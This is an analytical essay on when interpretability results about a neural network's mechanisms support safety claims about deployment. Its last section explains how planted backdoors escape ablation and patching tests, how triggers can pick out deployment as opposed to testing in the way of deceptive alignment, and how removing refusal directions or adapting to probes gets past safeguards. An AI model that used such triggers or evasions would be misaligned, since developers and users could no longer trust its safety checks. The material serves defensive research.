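# How Far a Neural Network Mechanism Must Hold to Support Safety Claims About Deployment

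## What it means for a mechanism to hold beyond the inputs studied

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. Researchers pick a behaviour and look for its mechanism, which is the set of internal parts, and the causal relations among them, that produce the behaviour. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, group this work with mechanistic explanation in biology and neuroscience. In their view, a key virtue of such explanations is that they help people see how to change or control the thing explained.

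To judge whether a model is safe, developers need to know how it will behave on inputs nobody has tried. Understanding a mechanism seems more useful for this than having a record of past outputs. But researchers find mechanisms by experimenting on particular inputs, usually not very many.

Suppose a team studies how a chatbot refuses harmful requests. Using 300 such requests, they find a small group of components and show that disabling it makes the model comply. The developer cites this result as a reason to expect refusals in real use, where people send millions of messages in dozens of languages and some try hard to get around the refusals. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss a very similar case. The experiment supports the claim that changing these components changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the team has found *the* refusal mechanism or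 that the finding carries over to new jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's refusals).

Overreach of this kind seems to be common, at least in wording. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the experiments could support. That count depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely, so it is better evidence of ambiguous language than of false results.

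The inference from 300 requests to millions of messages might still be sound. Judging it requires knowing what the experiments measure and what it would mean for the mechanism to "hold" on a message outside the 300. Both are easiest to see with a much simpler behaviour in a much smaller model.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model that is very small by current standards. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next. The intermediate numbers it computes are its activations. Much of the computation happens in its 144 attention heads, twelve in each of twelve layers, which move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head assigns weights to the tokens so far, collects information from the heavily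 weighted ones, and adds the result to a running total that later components use. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. Each layer also contains an MLP, a block that processes each position separately.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how this model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They generated prompts from 15 templates, filling the slots from a list of 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects. They scored the model by the logit difference, in this example the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

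Even this baseline is specific to one set of prompts and one scoring method. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the paper's own IOI prompts. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, since Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the model gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John", even if it gave other words a higher probability than either.

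Their explanation is that the model carries out a simple algorithm:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

A different set of heads performs each step. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first one and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where. S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the name mover heads' attention to John. The name mover heads then attend to Mary and copy her name to the output.

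A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. This one has 26 heads. Besides those just described, it includes some that detect the repetition in another way, a few that make the right answer less likely, and a group of backup name movers that take over the copying when an experimenter disables the main name movers.

### How researchers test a circuit

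A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. It can show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond would not use it. To test a mechanism, researchers therefore change something inside the model and measure the effect on the output.

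Ablation replaces a component's output with an uninformative value. Wang and colleagues used each head's mean output over prompts that had the same template but three unrelated names. No name repeats in those prompts, so the mean carries no information about which name to discard, but it preserves the grammar of the sentence. They did not use zero because it gave noisy results and later components may depend on the usual level of the signal.

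In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two prompts and copies an activation from one run into the other. If the output changes, the activation has a causal effect on it. Wang and colleagues built their circuit mostly with path patching, a refinement that copies the activation only along selected routes, such as from one head directly to the output. They averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

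An interchange intervention is a patch that tests a specific prediction. The researcher supposes that an activation stores one variable of the algorithm, such as "which name repeats". They copy in the activation from a prompt where another name repeats, and check whether the model gives the answer that the algorithm would give if only that variable changed. Joshi and colleagues list this among the methods that can distinguish a causal role from a correlation.

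To score a whole circuit, one ablates everything outside it and compares what is left with the full model. This is faithfulness. Write M for the model, C for the circuit, p for the distribution of IOI prompts, and f for the logit difference. Then

F(C) = E[ f(C(X); X) ], with X drawn from p,

is the circuit's average performance, and the measure of faithfulness is the gap |F(M) − F(C)|. A smaller gap means a more faithful circuit. For the IOI circuit the gap is 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance.

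That formula depends on the distribution p, so a circuit's faithfulness is always relative to a set of inputs. The 87% is an average over sentences from 15 templates. Averaging can also hide errors that cancel out. A circuit that overshot the model by 2 on half the prompts and undershot it by 2 on the other half would get a perfect score.

The result also depends on the ablation method. Wang and colleagues computed the means separately for each template, so the "disabled" heads still supplied whatever was constant within each template. They also left the MLPs running, although the model could not do the task at all once they knocked out every MLP after the first layer. The 26 heads therefore do the task with a good deal of help, most of which the explanation does not describe.

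Faithfulness alone also cannot pick out the right circuit. A smaller version, without the backup heads and the heads that push against the answer, had a gap of only 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46. But the backup heads do matter in the full model. When Wang and colleagues disabled its three main name movers, the logit difference fell by just 5% because other heads compensated. They therefore added a completeness test, which requires the circuit and the model to perform alike after any group of heads K is removed from both, so that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| stays small. The circuit passed for groups chosen at random or by type, but a deliberate search for bad cases found groups with a gap as large as 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

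Two circuits can match the model about equally well on the discovery set, the prompts on which researchers found the mechanism and first tested it, but differ in how well they match the model when something inside it changes. An ablation causes such a change, and an unfamiliar input might too.

### Invariance and stability

Philosophers of science faced a version of this difficulty in biology and economics, which explain things despite having few laws without exceptions. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), James Woodward proposed that a generalisation can explain without being a law. It must describe how the effect would change if someone changed the cause, but it can do this within a limited domain and fail outside it. On this view, a circuit that describes GPT-2 small on only some inputs could still be a genuine explanation, though it would remain to be determined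 how wide a range of inputs it covers.

The central notion is the intervention, a change made to X to find out whether X affects Y. It must affect Y only through X and must not be correlated with Y's other causes. Woodward's example is a barometer. Falling air pressure lowers the reading and also brings storms, so the reading predicts the weather. If a random number generator chooses the readings and the needle is nailed in place at each one, the correlation disappears, because the reading never caused the storms.

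In patching, the experimenter sets a value inside a neural network regardless of what the earlier layers computed. This fits Woodward's conditions for an intervention more closely than experiments in most sciences do, because the experimenter can rerun the same input with everything upstream held fixed, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. Millière and Buckner also use the interventionist account to explain what a causal claim about a language model means.

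A causal relation is invariant if it continues to hold when interventions change its own variables. The ideal gas law is invariant in this sense, since heating a gas at constant volume raises the pressure by the amount the law gives. Woodward contrasts this with the fact that every coin in Bill Clinton's pocket on a certain day was a dime. That would have stayed true if Mars had been elsewhere in its orbit or the air pressure in Paris had been lower, but it would have become false if somebody had dropped a penny into the pocket, because being there does not turn a penny into a dime.

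Stability is a different property. A relation is stable if it still holds when background conditions change. Background conditions are features of the input or setting that the explanation does not mention. The relation in the coin example is stable at least across changes of location, such as to Mars or Paris.

A dependence can also be real but hold only under particular background conditions. In *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006), Woodward describes a case in which Billy has promised to throw a rock at a bottle if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She does, and the bottle shatters. The shattering depends on the scratch, but it would not without Billy or his promise.

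The literature does not use these terms uniformly. Woodward (2000) applies "invariance" to both kinds of change, but treats a relation as explanatory only if it holds under interventions on its own variables. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, uses "invariance" to mean that a statement stays true when the environment changes, which is closer to stability as defined here.

Both properties come in degrees. *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (Hitchcock and Woodward, 2003) gives the example of a formula for the height of a plant, Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U, where X₁ is the amount of water, X₂ is the amount of fertiliser and U is unknown sources of error. The formula may predict height well for moderate changes in watering, but it fails if the gardener pours the whole season's water on the plant on the last day. It is therefore invariant over some range of watering and for some ways of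 delivering the water, and a theory of plant physiology would presumably be more invariant.

They also treat an explanation's failure under new background conditions as a sign that it is missing a variable. Galileo's law relates the height of a drop to the time of the fall, and it fails on Mars because it leaves out the planet's mass and radius. Newton's theory includes both, so it treats a change of planet as a change in its own variables rather than in the background. On this view, if a circuit works in some contexts and not in others, something in the context determines whether it works, and a better explanation would include it.

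Hitchcock and Woodward point out that any true relation survives countless irrelevant changes, such as changes in the price of tea in China. A long list of background changes that a circuit has survived therefore matters little unless those changes had some chance of breaking it. They also argue that a formula that gives right answers only at isolated values, and fails everywhere in between, does not explain anything. They require a relation to hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values. This requirement is clear enough for heights and times, but it is harder to apply to prompts because text has no obvious measure of distance.

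### The two tests applied to IOI

The IOI algorithm's variables are which names occur, where they occur, and which one repeats. Changing these variables tests invariance, and the simplest way to change them is to edit the prompt. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" should switch the answer to "John".

Wang and colleagues also kept the prompt unchanged and replaced only the output of the S-inhibition heads with what those heads produce on altered prompts. The table gives the average logit difference after some of these patches. A negative number means the wrong name now has a higher logit, on average, than the correct one.

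| Source of the patched signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 3.55 |
| Random names in the same positions | 2.45 |
| Mary and John swapped in the opening clause | −0.99 |
| Mary repeated instead of John | −3.16 |

With the last patch the preference reverses almost completely, although the text still has two Johns and one Mary. The heads send two signals, one for the position of the repeated name and one for the name itself. The position signal is coded as 1 when original and −1 when inverted, and the name signal as 1, 0 or −1 when original, random or inverted. With this coding, 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name approximates the logit difference in all six combinations, with a mean error of 7% of the baseline. This is the sort of relation Woodward has in mind, a rule for how the output changes when one changes the cause, and it is good evidence of invariance within the 15 templates.

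The description of the algorithm does not specify the template, text length, topic or language, so varying these background conditions tests its stability. Wang and colleagues tested length by taking the S-inhibition signal from prompts with a longer opening, keeping the distance between the two Johns the same. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. This test does not cover other sentence structures, dialogue or names that take several tokens. Wang and colleagues also say that prompts which repeat both names fall outside their analysis.

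A rule about a model's behavior can hold under some changes to the prompt and fail under others. Suppose every prompt named the indirect object first, as the original example about Mary and John does. A researcher might conclude that the model outputs whichever name comes first. This rule would fit every prompt, and it would still fit if the store became a park or the drink became a book. But if the first two names were swapped, giving "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the rule would predict "John" and the model would output "Mary". The rule fit the original prompts only because they always put the indirect object first. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by using both name orders.

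Conversely, a circuit could be invariant but unstable. It might respond correctly to every swap of names within the templates but play no part when the same sentence appears halfway through a long conversation. The model might still answer "Mary" there by using other heads. Correct behaviour in a new context is therefore not evidence that the mechanism held there, and a researcher who looks only at outputs could miss the change.

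Patching experiments mostly test invariance, but deployment mostly changes the background conditions. The refusal team in the opening case learned how disabling certain components affects the model's responses to 300 requests. Their developer needs to know whether those components still govern refusal when requests differ in language, length and subject, and more patching on the same 300 requests can't show that.

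### Out of distribution, relative to a named set

People often express this worry by saying that an explanation may fail "out of distribution". This phrase is only meaningful relative to a particular distribution. An input is out of distribution relative to a set of inputs if the process that produced the set would never, or almost never, produce that input.

At least three sets of inputs matter for a language model: the text it was trained on, the discovery set used to find the explanation, and the inputs it will receive in deployment. A news sentence about one senator handing a bill to another is ordinary relative to the web text GPT-2 was trained on, but out of distribution relative to the 15 IOI templates. A string of random tokens, such as Wang and colleagues used to check some of their heads, is out of distribution relative to both. So a developer who shows that deployment inputs resemble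 the training data has evidence about how well the model may perform, but not about whether a given circuit explains that performance.

The size of the discovery set is a poor guide to its breadth. With 100 names and its lists of places and objects, the IOI recipe can generate millions of distinct sentences, all built on the same 15 templates. The proportions of input types in deployment also matter, even when no single input is new. A circuit that matched the model on fourteen templates and failed on the fifteenth would have a high average score, but that average would fall sharply if most users wrote sentences of the fifteenth type.

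Lopez-Paz gives the example of a network that has learned to add three-digit binary numbers without error but may fail on four digits. It may have memorised a table of sums, or it may carry out the correct algorithm for three digits and then behave unpredictably on longer numbers, because nothing in its training constrained it there. In the second case, a researcher who studied three-digit sums could describe the algorithm correctly, confirm it with every patch they tried, and still have no grounds for predicting how the network would add four-digit numbers.

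## Stating the safety claim and the inputs it covers

A researcher can limit a claim about the adding network to "three-digit binary numbers". Prompts have no equally convenient measure, so a researcher making a claim about a language model has to describe in more detail which prompts the claim covers.

A developer might want to rely on a claim such as "this circuit controls refusal". To make the claim testable, its author has to specify the behaviour, the mechanism, the contexts, the interventions, the tolerated error, and whether the claim holds on average across inputs or for every input.

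### Six parts of a testable claim

A model may refuse a request because the request is harmful or because the model does not know the answer, and the two refusals can look much the same. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared these behaviours using 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set had one prompt for each type of refusal, plus a near-identical version of each that the model should answer. A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their matched prompts also separated knowledge refusals from theirs with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. A developer who validated a "refusal" probe on questions about made-up people would therefore learn little about how the probe handles requests for weapons.

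The author also has to identify the mechanism well enough for someone else to intervene on it, and describe what it does in a way that the data can distinguish from the alternatives. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose data includes no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that responds to the male doctors might detect doctors or men. The data can't show which, but the two descriptions imply different responses to a female doctor.

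Whether a claim about refusal holds can depend on the prompts and the intervention used to test it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, gathered 11 types of prompt that models decline, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. For each type they computed a direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on those prompts and on harmless ones. They then added the direction to the model's activations or removed it. Adding a direction raised refusal of harmful requests to 88% or more in 31 of 33 combinations of direction and model, and the models refused harmless requests nearly as often. When they removed a direction computed from safety prompts, refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, beyond their abilities or addressed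 to them as if they were human. The claim "this direction controls refusal" therefore fairly describes the effect of adding the direction, but not of removing it.

Even the format of the text can matter. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which a refusal feature found with chat-formatted text failed to generalise to ordinary web text in the same model.

A safety claim needs to state how the tolerated error is measured and, for a detector, at what threshold. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe to flag malicious prompts, then added about three ordinary typing errors to each test prompt. The probe's AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign one, fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. But at a threshold where 1% of benign prompts raise a false alarm, the share of malicious prompts caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, which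 means the probe missed more than five times as many.

Let d(x) be the error on input x and ε the largest error the developer will accept. A claim can bound either the average error, so that E[d(x)] ≤ ε with x drawn from a named distribution, or the error on every input, so that d(x) ≤ ε for each x in a named region.

The table fills in the six parts for an invented refusal claim.

| Part | A testable version |
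|---|---|
| Behaviour | Declining to explain how to make a weapon, as judged by a named classifier |
| Mechanism | One direction, computed from a published set of prompts in one version of the model |
| Contexts | Single English messages under 200 tokens, drawn from last month's weapons requests |
| Interventions | Removing the direction at every layer |
| Tolerated error | Refusal falls from at least 95% to at most 5% |
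| Average or every input | Average |

One experiment could show the new claim to be false, while it is hard to say what would count against the original. However, the new claim does not cover French, long conversations or other harmful requests. Joshi and colleagues include this kind of limit in their checklist for researchers, which ends with "This applies to: (and not beyond)".

### Three levels of evidence

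The verb "controls" also needs the right type of evidence. Joshi and colleagues use three levels of evidence from computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, with refusal as their example.

At the associational level, the researcher only observes the model, recording whether it refused each prompt (y) and checking whether some activation h predicts refusal, so that p(y | h) ≠ p(y). As with any probe, a positive result supports only the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer where h was recorded.

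At the interventional level, the researcher sets the activation to a chosen value h̃, written do(h := h̃), and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y). The experiment with 300 harmful requests was interventional, so its result covers only the tested conditions.

Answers at the counterfactual level apply only to one particular run. After a jailbreak succeeds, for example, a researcher might ask what change to the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt. On this account, answering that question requires a structural model, which specifies how the variables determine one another and what stays fixed when one of them changes.

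The boundary of this top level is unsettled. If a network runs without randomness, rerunning the same prompt with one activation replaced (patching) seems to answer the counterfactual question directly. Joshi and colleagues leave open when it does. Their checklist counts interchange interventions as counterfactual evidence, but in one appendix they argue that these interventions fall short of it.

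Moving to a higher level of causal evidence does not widen the range of inputs the evidence covers, which matters for claims about deployment. Counterfactual evidence is the strongest of the three levels, but it may cover only a single prompt. Researchers who judge interpretability by its practical usefulness, and care less about causal levels, still have to say which inputs a method was useful on.

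### How researchers word their claims

In the audit of 186 claims, Joshi and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 read the 50 papers, extract the claims and score each one for the level of evidence that the method can provide and the level that the wording implies. "Predicts" counted as associational, "mediates" as interventional, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. The wording exceeded the method in 53.5% of the 185 claims with valid scores, by one level in 41.1% and by two in 12.4%. The usual pattern was a patching result described as "the circuit" for a task. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers.

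The figure is uncertain because the papers were not a random sample and the coding rules treated "may encode" as equivalent to "encodes". When seven language models scored the same claims from identical instructions, the share with overstated wording ranged from 34% to 66%. Their agreement on the wording score was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is below the 0.6 threshold the team had set in advance. The rules are also open to dispute, because the audit treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim while the checklist in the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational one. The safest conclusion seems to be that between a third and two thirds of these claims invite a stronger reading than the experiments support.

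Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, had two human coders audit 30 papers for identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experiment singles out the claimed cause. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the patch does not switch on a normally dormant parallel route. In 19 to 26 of the papers, depending on how disagreements were resolved, they found a metric such as faithfulness used in place of a stated assumption. They also report that none of the 30 papers had a section on these assumptions, but the coders worked from abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, which cannot show what sections a paper contains. A single coder who examined the main text of ten papers also found no dedicated section, although six of the papers discussed some assumptions.

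Lin and Liu want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed. When the conclusion is about deployment, the crucial assumptions are about how deployment inputs differ from the tested ones.

### Carrying a result over to new inputs

Medicine and social science face this problem whenever a trial in one place informs decisions in another. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) calls a causal effect transportable if researchers can work out its value in a new population from the original experiment, observations of the new population, and stated assumptions about how the two populations differ.

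In their main example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment x on an outcome y in each age group z. New Yorkers are older on average. If the effect within each age group is the same in both cities, then

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z), summed over the age groups z,

where the asterisk marks New York. One takes the Los Angeles result for each age group and weights it by that group's share of New York's population.

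The same calculation works for prompts. Suppose a team removes a refusal direction and measures how often the model still refuses. Suppose also that 90% of the harmful requests in the test set are direct and 10% use role-play, while in deployment 40% are direct and 60% use role-play.

| | Direct | Role-play | Test set | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, intact model | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 74% |
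| Refusal rate, direction removed | 5% | 50% | 9.5% | 32% |
| Drop, in percentage points | 90 | 10 | 82 | 42 |

The deployment drop is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 10 = 42 points, about half the drop the team saw in testing. The direction accounts for most refusal in the test set, but most of the refusals it leaves unexplained in deployment come from role-play, where it has little effect.

This prediction assumes that removing the direction has the same average effect on role-play requests in deployment as in the test set. It also assumes that the team tested every type of request. If a tenth of deployment requests belonged to some untested type, and the rest kept the same proportions, the drop could be from 27.8 to 47.8 points. That uncertainty may be tolerable for a claim about the average, but tests that miss a tenth of requests can't support a claim about every input.

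Adjusting for the wrong groups can be worse than not adjusting at all. Pearl and Bareinboim suppose that researchers did not record age and use language proficiency as a stand-in. If the two cities have the same age distribution but New Yorkers acquire language skills younger, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting by proficiency would distort it. The recorded data could look the same if the cities differed in age, so researchers cannot choose the right formula from the data alone and have to know why the populations differ.

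Reweighting by prompt length could mislead the refusal team in the same way. Suppose every long request in the test set was role-play, while the long requests in deployment are direct requests with a document pasted in. If the documents don't affect refusal, the true drop is 90 points, but reweighting by length would still give an estimate of 42 points.

Pearl and Bareinboim make such assumptions visible by drawing a causal diagram and marking each variable whose causes might work differently in the new population. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that its causes work the same way in both populations. If every variable is marked, the original experiment is no help.

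A language model has one advantage over a city, because its weights are the same in testing and deployment. Removing the direction therefore has the same effect each time the model receives the same full input, apart from any randomness in generating text. But users rarely repeat a test prompt exactly, and a group such as "role-play" may combine prompts that the model processes differently. Applying test results to deployment therefore depends on finding groups of prompts on which the mechanism works the same way, which is the same task as finding the variable that an explanation has left out.

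### What different deployment claims require

Suppose a developer says that a model gives weapons instructions in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations, given last month's mix of users and requests. If the evidence comes from a mechanism, that mechanism has to be stable on average over this mix, but it can fail on unusual inputs if they are rare enough. A large enough random sample of outputs could support the same claim without any mechanism. Knowing the mechanism helps mainly when the mix changes, because the developer can then reweight the results to match. The claim would no longer apply if somebody published a new jailbreak and many users copied it.

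A developer might instead claim that a detector built on the mechanism will keep working when inputs shift. This requires the activation that the detector reads to remain linked to the harmful property closely enough that the detector's threshold can stay fixed. The activation need not cause the harmful output, but the detector will miss any harmful output that the model can produce without changing the activation.

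Such links often weaken. When David and colleagues tested detectors on datasets held out of training, AUC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, even without typos. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes for cyberattack requests did poorly on long inputs after training on short ones. This was partly because averaging over a long text dilutes a brief harmful passage, so one of the paper's new designs relies on the highest-scoring tokens instead. That helped with long inputs, but broad generalisation also required varied training data, and the probes did little to stop attackers who adapted to them. Google has nevertheless deployed probes informed by this work, which is reasonable if they are one safeguard among several.

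Some shifts do less damage. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe for errors in which a model mixes up which facts in its prompt belong together. Without retraining, the probe kept its advantage over the model's own confidence on all six models when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed, and on five models with two changes at once. This is encouraging, but a probe can beat the model's confidence and still do worse than it did before the shift.

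The most demanding claim is that a behaviour never occurs in a stated region of inputs. The region needs a boundary that someone can check, such as "messages under 200 tokens with no attachments" rather than "normal use". The mechanism has to hold on every input in that region, under every combination of background conditions. The claim is about the whole model, so understanding one circuit is not enough. In GPT-2 small, backup heads took over when Wang and colleagues disabled the main name movers, and a harmful behaviour might also have a second route. Even if a refusal circuit responded to every weapons request in the region, other components might still produce the instructions for one of them, which would make the claim false.

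## Why a clean result on sampled prompts cannot rule out a trigger

A claim that a model never gives weapons instructions can be false if someone has planted a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. The trigger may be a particular string, a topic or a situation. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so a team that studies its refusals on ordinary prompts could find a refusal mechanism, confirm it by ablation and patching, and still miss the backdoor.

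### Two models with the same test results

Let g(x) be the behaviour the developer wants, such as refusing weapons requests, and h(x) a harmful alternative, such as answering them. Both are sets of logits, so one can add and subtract them. Let t(x) be a trigger test, which equals 1 if the prompt x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. Now compare two models:

- Model A computes g(x).
- Model B computes g(x) + s(x), where s(x) = t(x) · (h(x) − g(x)).

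Without the trigger, s(x) is 0 and model B outputs g(x). With the trigger, the two g terms cancel and B outputs h(x). Suppose a separate component of B computes s directly from the prompt, and A has a component in the same place that always outputs 0.

A team studies both models on prompts without the trigger:

- Ablating the extra component replaces 0 with the average of many 0s, so neither model changes.
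- Patching in that component's output from another trigger-free prompt also replaces 0 with 0.
- Ablating or patching some part of g has the same effect on both models, because the extra component adds 0 either way.
- Ablating everything except g changes nothing, so g is a perfectly faithful circuit for both models. It also passes the completeness test that Wang and colleagues used, because removing the same parts from the circuit and the model leaves them equal.

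The argument against inferring safety from these results has four premises:

1. The prompts in the experiments do not contain the trigger.
2. On such prompts, every ablation and patch gives the same result in A and B.
3. Results that are equally probable under two hypotheses do not favour either one.
4. The claim that the model never answers weapons requests is true of A and false of B.

Bayes' rule makes the third premise precise. If E is the set of experimental results, then

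P(B | E) / P(A | E) = [P(E | B) / P(E | A)] × [P(B) / P(A)].

The first two premises make the term in the first brackets equal to 1, so the experiments do not change the odds that the model has a backdoor. Testing 300,000 prompts instead of 300 would not help unless one of them contained the trigger.

### How likely a sample is to contain the trigger

Modern language models have vocabularies of roughly 100,000 tokens or more. With 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000⁹, or about 10⁴⁶, possible nine-token strings, so a random one matches a fixed nine-token trigger about once in 10⁴⁶ draws. Drawing a billion strings a second since the Big Bang would give about one chance in 2 × 10¹⁹ of finding the trigger. A random 1,000-token prompt contains 992 nine-token strings, which improves the odds per prompt by a factor of only about a thousand.

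People do not write random strings, so a familiar phrase would turn up much sooner than this, and gibberish might never appear. Short triggers are also much easier to find, since a team could try all 128,000 one-token triggers. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred language models with planted backdoors, then tested some of them with 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers. In most of the tested models, the planted trigger was among the strings that best defeated refusals. But many other tokens also worked, because the tampering had made the models easier to jailbreak in general.

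A trigger can also be semantic, which means it depends on a prompt's content or style and not on exact words. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) lists sentence structures, writing styles and statistical patterns spread over many words among the triggers that attackers have used. An unlimited number of prompts can match such a trigger. If one user message in 10,000 matches it, a sample of 300 messages has a 3% chance of including a match, but a sample of several tens of thousands probably would include one. The first premise is therefore weak when the trigger is semantic and common and the sample is large.

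However, this calculation assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the messages in deployment. The trigger might be a sign that the model is in real use rather than under test, and such a sign could be present in every deployment message and absent from every test prompt. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when there are subtle cues that it is in training and stops when they are missing.

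### Forcing the model into unusual states

The second premise holds for the toy model because s is a single component, but it can fail if the trigger test has several parts. Suppose nine detectors each respond to one token of the trigger, and a final component responds only when all nine are on. Many ordinary prompts contain one of the nine tokens. A team that copied each detector's "on" value from a different prompt could activate the backdoor even though none of those prompts contained the whole trigger.

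Researchers would have to choose the right nine components and patch them all at once. A model with 1,000 components has about 2.7 × 10²¹ sets of nine. A search guided by the model's gradients can do much better than trying these sets blindly, so interventions have a real chance of finding things that prompts alone would not.

Misbehavior caused by changing a model's internal values may be ambiguous evidence of a trigger. Joad and colleagues made ordinary models with no planted backdoor answer many harmful requests by removing a refusal direction. A team that makes a model misbehave by forcing an internal value still needs to show that some prompt can produce that value.

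### Looking for the trigger in the weights

Unlike model A, model B needs weights to compute s. Someone analysing the weights might therefore distinguish the models without seeing the trigger, and nothing in the four premises suggests otherwise. Researchers have found the circuits behind some planted triggers.

But this is not easy even for simple backdoors. Hughes and colleagues measured the size of the refusal direction at each layer and found too little difference between clean and backdoored models to be useful. When they optimised a prompt to defeat refusal, they found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A third method, which measured how sharply each token changed the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. All three methods require the defender to know which behaviour the attacker wanted. They think this is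 unavoidable because normal models also change their behaviour in response to many harmless cues. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" make a model reply in Spanish.

Searching for parts of the network that are inactive on ordinary prompts, as s is in the toy model, can miss a trigger. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample, found by Thomas Read, that uses two logical formulas on strings of n bits. The simple formula outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1. A longer formula gives the same output on every string except one, all 1s followed by a single 0. With 100 bits, that is one string in about 10³⁰. Yet on random strings, every gate in the longer formula receives each possible combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so a search for inactive parts would find nothing. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is almost always off, which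 suggests that a defender may need to simplify a network before inspecting it.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect efficiently

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

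The most general theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier if the user has only black-box access, meaning they can only submit inputs and see outputs. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and which most of cryptography depends on. Even someone who has the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the tampered model differs from the original. They might, however, notice suspicious machinery in the model, which this backdoor does not hide.

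With white-box access, the bank has all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectability here for only two kinds of network, each with one hidden layer of random weights. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The other assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of fully connected points hidden in a large random graph. In both cases, the attacker can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

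This is far from a theorem about today's language models, which have many layers and learn all their weights. The lattice-based backdoor also has a weakness. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that someone without the attacker's secret can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better.

Bogdanov and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to a class of deep networks. In their version, no amount of computing power can reliably distinguish tampered weights from untampered ones. The result requires a random first layer that stays fixed during training and later layers that roughly preserve distances. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that receive nearly the same output, but it does not switch the model to an arbitrary harmful behaviour.

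The closest results for language models are weaker or less practical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes earlier work that built backdoors into transformers, the type of network behind current language models. No efficient search can find the trigger, even with access to the weights, but an inspector might still detect that a backdoor is present. Other work hides the backdoor itself by obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this method covers language models but remains impractical.

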